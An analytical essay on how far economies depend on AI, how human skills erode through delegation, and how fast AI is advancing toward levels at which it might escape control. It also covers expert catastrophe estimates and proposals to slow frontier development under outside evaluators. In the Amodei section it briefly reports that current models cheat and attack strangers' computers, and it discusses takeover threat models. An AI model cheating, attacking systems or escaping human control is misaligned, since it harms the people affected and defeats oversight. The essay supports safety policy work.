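On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban at the end of the month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used the ban as a natural experiment, looking at more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code, and it records the time of everything its users do. If the Italians' output fell just after the ban and their neighbours' output didn't, the ban was probably the reason.

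They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. But they measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. Developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile published a release on about 2.4% of days, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their work showed no statistically significant change, and developers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

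A year later the same economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days on each side of the ban. They also counted any productive activity, such as submitting or reviewing code. This time they found no significant effect on overall output, but the Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", which is a bug report or a request on a project's to-do list.

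The effects varied with experience. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Earlier users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that they couldn't spot. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They add that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

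The two papers' results differ mainly because they use different measures. Releases are so rare that a few postponements can halve the rate. If a programmer put off a release from Monday to Thursday, the release rate would appear to collapse and then recover. The later result is more reliable, and the 50% figure isn't good evidence of a fall in total work.

Many Italians also got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days. In 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the time people spent getting around the ban might explain the fall in releases. Some programmers never lost ChatGPT, so a ban that nobody could evade might have had larger effects. Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot all remained available.

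ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. Programmers had learned their trade without it, and employers had had little time to reorganise work around it. The Italian results therefore provide very little evidence about dependence at the end of 2026.

Later studies of productivity give a rough idea of how much output people might lose now without AI. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, found that AI made people 20% to 60% more productive in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. A worker who gets 30% more done with AI would lose about 23% of her output on those tasks without it, since 1/1.3 is about 0.77. With a gain of 60%, she would lose 37.5%. But most of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and the models have improved a great deal since. The calculation also assumes that she can still work as well as she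 did before she had AI.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US Defense Department spent much of 2026 replacing Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop immediately, but he gave the Pentagon six months, until the end of August, because Claude was already part of its military platforms (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*).

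Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) noted that Claude was the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks. Analysts used it for research and intelligence work, and the defence contractor Palantir built it into the Maven Smart System, which sorts and analyses intelligence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, recalled a "whoa moment" when Pentagon leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

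In March the military was using Claude in its operations in Iran. Michael said the Pentagon couldn't "just rip out" the technology, Quartz reported. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that his colleague Cameron Stanley expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, but the magazine explained that the hard part was rewiring everything people had built around the old one.

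In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". The Korean journalist 정, in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. He puts the delay at about two months, but these dates imply five weeks at most.

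Michael was pleased with the replacements, saying that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Neither man is neutral, since Michael was defending his own department's decision and Palantir sells to the military.

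An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less happy with the military's AI. With Claude on a home computer, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI platform, where users couldn't build agents or connect AI to their inboxes. This shows that even a very good model is a poor substitute if it can't access the files and software people work with, but not that the new models were worse than Claude.

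The Pentagon needed about seven months to change suppliers even with three capable alternatives, a large budget and an order from the president. A smaller organisation would have fewer systems to convert, but also fewer engineers to do it. A bank that suspected its lending system had the wrong goals could not safely leave it in charge for seven months while preparing a replacement.

The Pentagon kept using Claude while engineers prepared its replacements, so the case does not show whether the military could do without AI and have analysts handle all that intelligence by hand. The other agencies might have provided better evidence because they had to stop using Claude at once, but they could also switch to other companies' models.

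Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June was sudden, but customers had not had time to build much around the model. Masnick, writing on Techdirt three days after the shutdown, noted that Anthropic had released it only a little over a week earlier. A company would find it harder to replace a model it had used for two years.

### When several providers fail together

Michael thought that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. If that model had fallen behind its rivals, the military would have been stuck with it. Using several suppliers solves this problem and protects against any one of them going bankrupt, but it helps less if they can all fail for the same reason.

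ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the same day, according to *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once*, a September 2026 newsletter from The Business Index. The newsletter attributes the outages to cloud infrastructure that the companies share. A newsletter is weak evidence of the cause, and the services could have failed on the same day for separate reasons. But shared infrastructure is a real danger, because a law firm that pays for two chatbots so that it always has a spare might not know that both run in the same data centre.

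Suppose a firm uses one chatbot and keeps another as a spare, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for 1% of 1% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each one's failures come from a shared cause, both will be down together for about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. The spare costs the same in both cases but is far less useful in the second.

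Outages that happen close together don't necessarily share a cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages struck Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

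AI may have contributed indirectly to one outage, at the National Security Agency. The director of national intelligence attributed it to the patching of software flaws, and organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. That would be a drawback of using AI to find flaws, but not a sign that the agency couldn't work without AI. The November outages show how much people rely on computer networks, but they aren't evidence of dependence on AI.

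### Whether people could take the work back

If every available AI system failed or became too dangerous to use, people would have to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence on whether they still could is the 2025 study by Budzyn and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues summarised as a 6% drop in tumour detection. The study involved 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that after 12 weeks of using AI, the doctors' detection rate without it was 21% lower than before.

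The two figures are consistent, because a fall of six percentage points from about 28% is a fall of roughly a fifth.

A fall of that size would matter to patients, since doctors can remove an adenoma before it becomes cancer only if they find it. But comparing one period with another can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients. It also doesn't show how quickly the doctors would recover. Losing the AI would be a much more serious problem for a hospital if its doctors needed a year of unaided work to regain their old detection rate than if they needed two weeks.

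Students may never acquire the skill. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 over four 90-minute sessions later scored 17% lower than other students on an exam without AI. A version that gave hints but no direct answers caused no such drop. So the harm may depend less on whether students use AI than on whether it does the exercises for them.

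Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In one study that Park and colleagues cite, 38% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness in a simulator, though their manual flying skills had held up fairly well. A profession can therefore keep the visible part of a skill while losing the judgement behind it. A hospital that checked only whether its doctors could still handle the instruments might miss a loss of judgement.

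Whether people can take over from AI also depends on how many of them can do the work. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of employees aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while studies in Denmark found labour-market effects of less than 1%. If the American pattern continued for a decade, some companies would have few people in their thirties who had ever done the work without AI. Refresher courses could not fix this shortage, because the companies would never have hired the missing workers.

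### The enrichment paradox

In March 2026 Park and colleagues published a mathematical model of how people lose skills to AI and why they may struggle to get them back. It describes human skill, *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of the work that people hand over to AI, *D*. Skill changes over time according to

*dH*/*dt* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The part before the minus sign is learning, and the part after it is forgetting. The constants α and β set how fast each happens. The learning part contains (1 − *D*) because people learn only from the work they still do. They also need some skill to gain more, because people learn a profession from those who already know it. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows for a little relearning when almost no skill is left, for example from textbooks.

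Recovery therefore slows as skill approaches zero. If the AI disappears, *D* is 0 and forgetting stops. A profession with half its skill left then learns at a rate of 0.51 × 0.5 × α, or about 0.26α. One with no skill left learns at 0.01 × 1 × α, or 0.01α, which is about 25 times slower. For example, a hospital with ten good radiologists can train ten more fairly quickly, but one with none has to start with books and old scans.

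Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover it, but their equation doesn't require recovery to take that long. If people stopped using AI completely, going from no skill to half of full skill would take a time of about 4.6/α, roughly four times the 1.1/α needed when starting from a quarter of full skill. Whether that means years or centuries depends on α. The researchers estimated α from national scores in school mathematics, and other skills, such as a surgeon's, might return much faster or much more slowly.

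A second equation describes how people decide to use AI. They hand over more work when AI is better at it than they are, and when other people are doing the same. As they hand over more, they get worse at the job, which makes AI look even better by comparison. In simulations, people kept more than 80% of their skill as long as AI stayed below 80% of expert ability, but human skill fell to about 16% when AI reached 90%. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply can make predator and prey populations less stable.

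The researchers place the danger point at about 85% of expert ability. By their comparison of exam and test scores, GPT-4 passed it in March 2023. If test scores were the right measure, many professions would already be heading for a collapse. But the researchers accept that these scores probably exaggerate what AI can do in real jobs, and they call the danger point a hypothesis.

The data they use can't confirm it either. They fitted the learning equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for reliance on AI. The fit was close, and scores tended to decline more steeply in countries with more internet use. But schools changed in many other ways over those years, and slowly falling scores are not evidence that a skill will suddenly collapse.

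Losing a skill to AI may matter less if people use the time they save to learn another. Few people miss doing long division by hand, for example. In a version of Park and colleagues' model with two skills, people's total ability rose slightly when they put all the time they saved into a skill that AI lacked, but they lost both skills when AI became good at both. The benefit of learning another skill therefore depends on how long there are valuable skills that AI lacks, and AI is now acquiring new ones quickly.

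### Practising without AI

Park and colleagues also simulated a rule that people must do part of their work without AI. They assumed that AI had 90% of expert ability and failed 5% of the time, so everyone got a little practice even without the rule. The figures below come from this simulation, not from measurements of real workers.

| Share of work that people must do without AI | Human skill in the long run (1 = full skill) |
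|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that one AI-free day in a five-day week would preserve 92% more skill than no rule, but people would still have less than a third of full skill. The researchers treat 0.5 as the minimum for resilience, and in their simulations only the 40% rule reaches it.

The lost output may still be acceptable. They assume people are about 20% less productive on days without AI, so one such day a week would reduce the week's output by about 4%, and two by 8%. A hospital might accept this for the doctors it would need in an emergency, but an advertising agency probably wouldn't. The 20% figure will also become less realistic as AI improves, because people will lose more output on each day without it.

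Aviation already has a similar practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots fly manually more often during quiet parts of a flight. The simulator results suggest that manual flying alone is not enough, since the pilots had kept their manual skills better than their awareness of what was going on. Pilots also need to practise working out where the aircraft is and what it should do next.

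Individual practice does not show whether a whole organisation can manage without AI. To test this, Park and colleagues recommend "fire drills", modelled on how armed forces train with damaged or missing equipment. An insurer could switch off its claims software on a planned morning and count how many claims its staff settled by hand. It might discover that they knew how to assess a claim but could not open the customer's file without the software. Pentagon leaders learned how much they relied on Claude only when they were about to lose it. They could have learned this earlier from a drill, when they still had time to act.

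Practising without AI on real patients is harder to justify, because the doctor may miss something the AI would have found. She could instead record her own findings before looking at the AI's. This would keep her in practice and still give the patient the benefit of the AI, though each examination would take longer. The hospital would still need an occasional drill with the AI switched off, and it could run the AI on the same scans afterwards to catch anything the doctors had missed.

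## Which danger could arrive first

How urgently a country should prepare for either danger depends partly on which will arrive first. Preparation could be slow, since a radiologist takes about ten years to train and nobody knows how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. A financial slump could come at any time, because investment and share prices already depend on AI. The timing of the other dangers is harder to predict, but AI is gaining ability much faster than businesses are coming to rely on it, so it could become capable enough to escape control while most organisations can still work without it.

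### How fast AI is improving

METR measures AI's progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

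Suppose the trend continues until a model can do a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. That requires

log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings,

which would take between nine and ten months. A model would then reach a working month around September 2027.

A time horizon of 167 hours is not a special threshold. A longer time horizon may make AI more able to undermine human control, but not more inclined to do so.

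The forecast may also be wrong. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact, although people work at very different speeds. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimate of how long they are.

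In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found a different problem. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. He points out that going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of AI's early progress less impressive than it looked. It matters less for a forecast that starts at 27 hours, because difficulty rises more steadily with length for longer tasks.

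A bigger concern is that a computer can check the answers to the tasks behind the 27-hour figure. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of a manager's month consists of judgements like these, which nobody can quickly mark right or wrong.

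AI companies' own work also seems to be harder than METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, OpenAI's agents complete only 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a time horizon of about three hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with internal company data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison may exaggerate AI's weakness, since researchers sometimes give an agent a task that nobody could complete. But Naam is right that real work is messier than a test.

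These disagreements change the date by a year or so. The table assumes steady growth in every case.

| Starting time horizon | Doubling time | Months until a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9 to 10 |
| 62 hours (2.3 times as long) | 3.6 months | 5 |
| 12 hours (2.3 times as short) | 3.6 months | 14 |
| 27 hours | 196 days, METR's older long-run estimate | 17 |
| 3 hours, from OpenAI's research tasks | 3.6 months | 21 |

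METR (2026) calculated the 196-day figure from models going back to GPT-2. Even the slowest case reaches a working month in 2028, although Naam argues that AI's ability to do real work is growing more slowly than assumed in the table.

AI progress could also speed up. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he is less confident that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers might run short of computing power for experiments. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

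Another test is closer to ordinary paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on more than half the projects, but the large gain in thirteen months shows that AI's progress isn't confined to METR's tests.

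### How fast economies are coming to rely on AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that rate, it would double in about 21 months. Businesses are adopting AI more slowly than it is improving, although time horizons and adoption measure different things and adoption can't exceed 100%.

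Older figures look much lower partly because the question was narrower. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. The share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau started asking about AI used in any business function (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Some owners who use a chatbot for their invoices may now hesitate to answer yes.

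Big firms are also much more likely to use AI than small ones, which the overall share doesn't show. Willison calculated from the Census data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with only 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. If a town had a 900-person hospital that used AI and nine five-person cafés that didn't, only 10% of its businesses would use AI, but that 10% would employ 95% of its workers. Nationally, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

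None of these figures measures dependence. A café that used a chatbot once to write a menu counts as a user, and so does an insurer that has replaced all its claims handlers with AI. The figures also leave out businesses that depend on AI indirectly, such as a shop that never uses it but may be unable to sell anything if its payment company's AI system fails. To measure dependence, researchers would need to know how much work would stop without AI and how soon people could resume it.

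The best available clues suggest that firms still depended little on AI in their daily operations early in 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, far more than in the Census data, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

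Tabarrok reports similar answers from the Census Bureau's survey of November 2025 to February 2026. 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest were split about evenly between increases and cuts. According to a National Academies summary of Census data, 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI had done so for only a small number of tasks. Most firms therefore probably still employ people who could take the work back from AI.

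This evidence is nearly a year old, and AI has improved a lot since. A few essential services may also already depend on AI without showing up in the averages. Still, the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by only 0.7% over the next three years. If they are roughly right, most firms will only slowly lose the ability to work without AI. But they may be wrong, since few of them could have planned for AI agents that do a freelancer's whole project.

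### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

How fast AI improves doesn't show how likely it is to escape control, so people rely largely on expert judgement to estimate that risk. In a September 2026 post on X, quoted by the British radio station Gaydio, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that "AI could kill all humans" in the next decade at more than 10%. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about AI building smarter versions of itself. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic after his post and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

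Christiano also estimated about 10%, but for a takeover within a year, which people might survive. Two experts can give the same estimate and still disagree widely about how soon the danger will come.

Surveys have the same difficulty. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely that outcome was to happen because people couldn't control AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Many researchers evidently had no settled estimate, and answered differently when the question mentioned a particular danger.

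A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants debated their forecasts. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, was 0.38%. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, which may not make them good at forecasting something unprecedented. Many of the experts had chosen their field because they were worried about AI. Both groups answered before almost all the progress described above, so their estimates are not a guide to current opinion.

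The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe at more than 10% by multiplying the probabilities of several steps leading to it. Reviewers who used his model reached widely different totals, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*.

Small disagreements about each step can compound. Two people might both describe each of four steps as "quite possible", but if one means an 80% chance and the other means 40%, their overall estimates would be 41% and 2.6%.

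Even one person's estimate can vary widely depending on how they summarize their uncertainty. Suppose you think each of the four steps has a probability of either 5% or 80%, and each possibility is equally likely. The average is 42.5% for each step and 3.3% for the whole chain. But in the typical case, where two steps are likely and two aren't, the chance of catastrophe is only 0.16%. Most of the average comes from the one case in 16 where all four steps are likely. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that averages mislead for this reason, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6%. This helps explain why estimates differ, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention can't ignore the one case in 16.

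Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to settle the matter. The estimates are good evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but they don't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk.

### What should come first in four possible futures

The priority depends on how quickly AI becomes dangerous and how much people rely on it by then. Suppose AI improves quickly while dependence stays shallow, so that by 2028 a model can do a month's work but banks still have loan officers and insurers still have claims handlers. Misalignment should then take priority, because the danger is close and developers have little time to prepare. Restraint would also do the least damage to existing services at this stage. A regulator could withdraw a suspect model on weak evidence, and most businesses would be inconvenienced for about a week.

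Ending the data-centre build-out or slowing new models could still be expensive, and it might not stay cheap for long for businesses to stop using AI. As AI improves, an insurer has more reason to dismiss the claims handlers it would need if it stopped using AI.

If capability grows quickly and dependence is already deep, a bank may learn that its AI lending system is dangerous only after its loan officers have left, and training new ones would take too long. The most urgent job would be to make the systems already in use safer and watch them more closely. Fallbacks would still matter for the few services that everything else depends on, such as payments and emergency care. The government should also keep new models out of those services until it knows they are safe.

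If AI progressed slowly and dependence on it stayed shallow, neither danger would justify drastic measures such as a ban on new data centres. Governments could fund alignment research, run occasional drills and find out which services would fail without AI. They would have time to learn from small accidents, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect.

Slow AI progress is less reassuring if dependence keeps growing. Suppose AI in 2040 is only a little more capable than it is now, but every hospital has spent those years using it to read scans. The experienced radiologists have retired, and few students have trained to replace them. In that case, a takeover still looks distant and dependence should be the priority. If AI later became dangerous, people would find it much harder to switch off. So someone who expects AI to take decades to become dangerous can treat alignment as less urgent, but has more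 reason to protect human skills.

For most services, the evidence from 2026 best fits rapid AI progress and shallow dependence, which favours putting misalignment first for now. Financial dependence is already deeper, and dependence may also be deeper in a few services. A hospital that waits until AI is plainly dangerous before protecting its radiologists' skills may have to train new radiologists, which takes ten years.

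## Whether AI development can be slowed

If misalignment should take priority for now, the natural response is to slow the development of new models until safety research catches up. Many people think this is impossible, including some who would like it to happen.

Their main reason is that no company can risk slowing down first. It may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and its investors have already paid for growth. Shareholders can check growth every quarter, but they have no similar test for caution. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The company also warned in the prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

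Others think restraint is realistic because so few people would have to agree to it. A handful of companies build the frontier models. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government could track a few big buyers of those chips much more easily than thousands of laboratories.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

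### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei went further and proposed that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders confirm they had done so, while training and research continued. He committed Anthropic to only the first of his plan's three steps.

The first step is to let outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with roughly the access an employee has. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Vonk (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*. The evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and a contract that lets them publish what they find. Anthropic can remove security secrets and commercially sensitive details, but it can't remove findings for being unfavourable. Amodei also asked governments to require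 the same of Anthropic's competitors. The rest of the plan relies on these evaluators, because a promise to slow down is of little use unless someone can check that it is being kept.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Anthropic can't do this alone, and some agreements might be illegal without the government's help.

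Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Vonk reports that these could range from a ban on using AI for biological weapons to a speed limit on AI that builds AI. Amodei thinks the most ambitious agreement is unlikely.

Amodei did not support the pause proposed in 2023 because he didn't see what anyone would have done with the time. That year's models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models do cheat and attack strangers' computers, so researchers can now study those failures. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers would spend some of that time on interpretability,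 the study of what happens inside a model. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants people to use AI.

This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but a pause has other uses. Governments could have spent 2023 writing laws and working out how to verify an agreement. Three years later, the industry's own employees were still asking for tools to verify one.

### What has happened since

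Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also take in evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Altman also told his employees that OpenAI was considering a slowdown, and the company had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea two days before the essay appeared, and neither Washington nor Beijing took it up (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*).

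On 29 September President Trump gathered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House, where they signed a one-page accord. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies are to enforce it themselves. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

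In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) lists several new measures he also announced. Whenever Anthropic finishes a model that is more capable than any before it, it will wait 14 days before letting that model help build better successors. It has delayed the first main stage of training its next model from November until at least January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could still drop them. He wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait longer than 14 days, perhaps 60 to 90, before using a new model in this way.

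The delays are short compared with the speed of progress. As a rough guide to that speed, METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

| Delay | Where it comes from | Growth in time horizons over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's voluntary wait | 9% |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's delay to its next model | 30% |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposed legal wait | 46% to 77% |
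| 1 year | The least that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk | Tenfold |

A waiting period would also slow progress by less than its full length, because researchers could carry on with the help of older models.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares Amodei to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows slightly when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that people have six more generations of Claude before they can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, close to what Amodei says he needs. But Anthropic has not adopted the longer wait on its own. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

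### Would a company slow down while its rivals carried on?

Amodei points out that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is 12 weeks ahead, a six-week delay would halve its lead. He believes the company does more good at the front, because companies competing for the same recruits copy the leader's safety practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a leader also pushes others to race. Both effects are probably real, but nobody has measured which is larger, and Anthropic has a financial interest in Amodei being right.

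So far investors have not punished AI companies much for slowing down. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delays. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the announcement may have reassured investors about lawsuits or regulation. OpenAI postponed its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it had other ways to raise money.

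Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many staff at both companies doubt that anyone can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem can be fixed, but others say training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Outside the companies, Häggström, Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have criticised the blogger Scott Alexander's argument against a company stopping on its own.

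The staff debate makes restraint more likely, since a company can't build a model without its researchers. But withholding a model doesn't necessarily slow development. A company could use its best model internally to build an even better one, with fewer outsiders able to see what it was doing. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

AI companies could slow down together without losing ground to each other, but competition law is an obstacle. If car makers agreed to build fewer cars, drivers would pay more, so the law forbids such agreements. An agreement to improve chatbots more slowly might similarly harm customers. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press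 reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

The subscribers may well lose their suit, because praising a competitor's essay is very different from signing a contract with him. The suit could still make company lawyers nervous about safety talks. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow them, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to hold the talks in the meantime. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to wait would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to make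 an agreement with each other.

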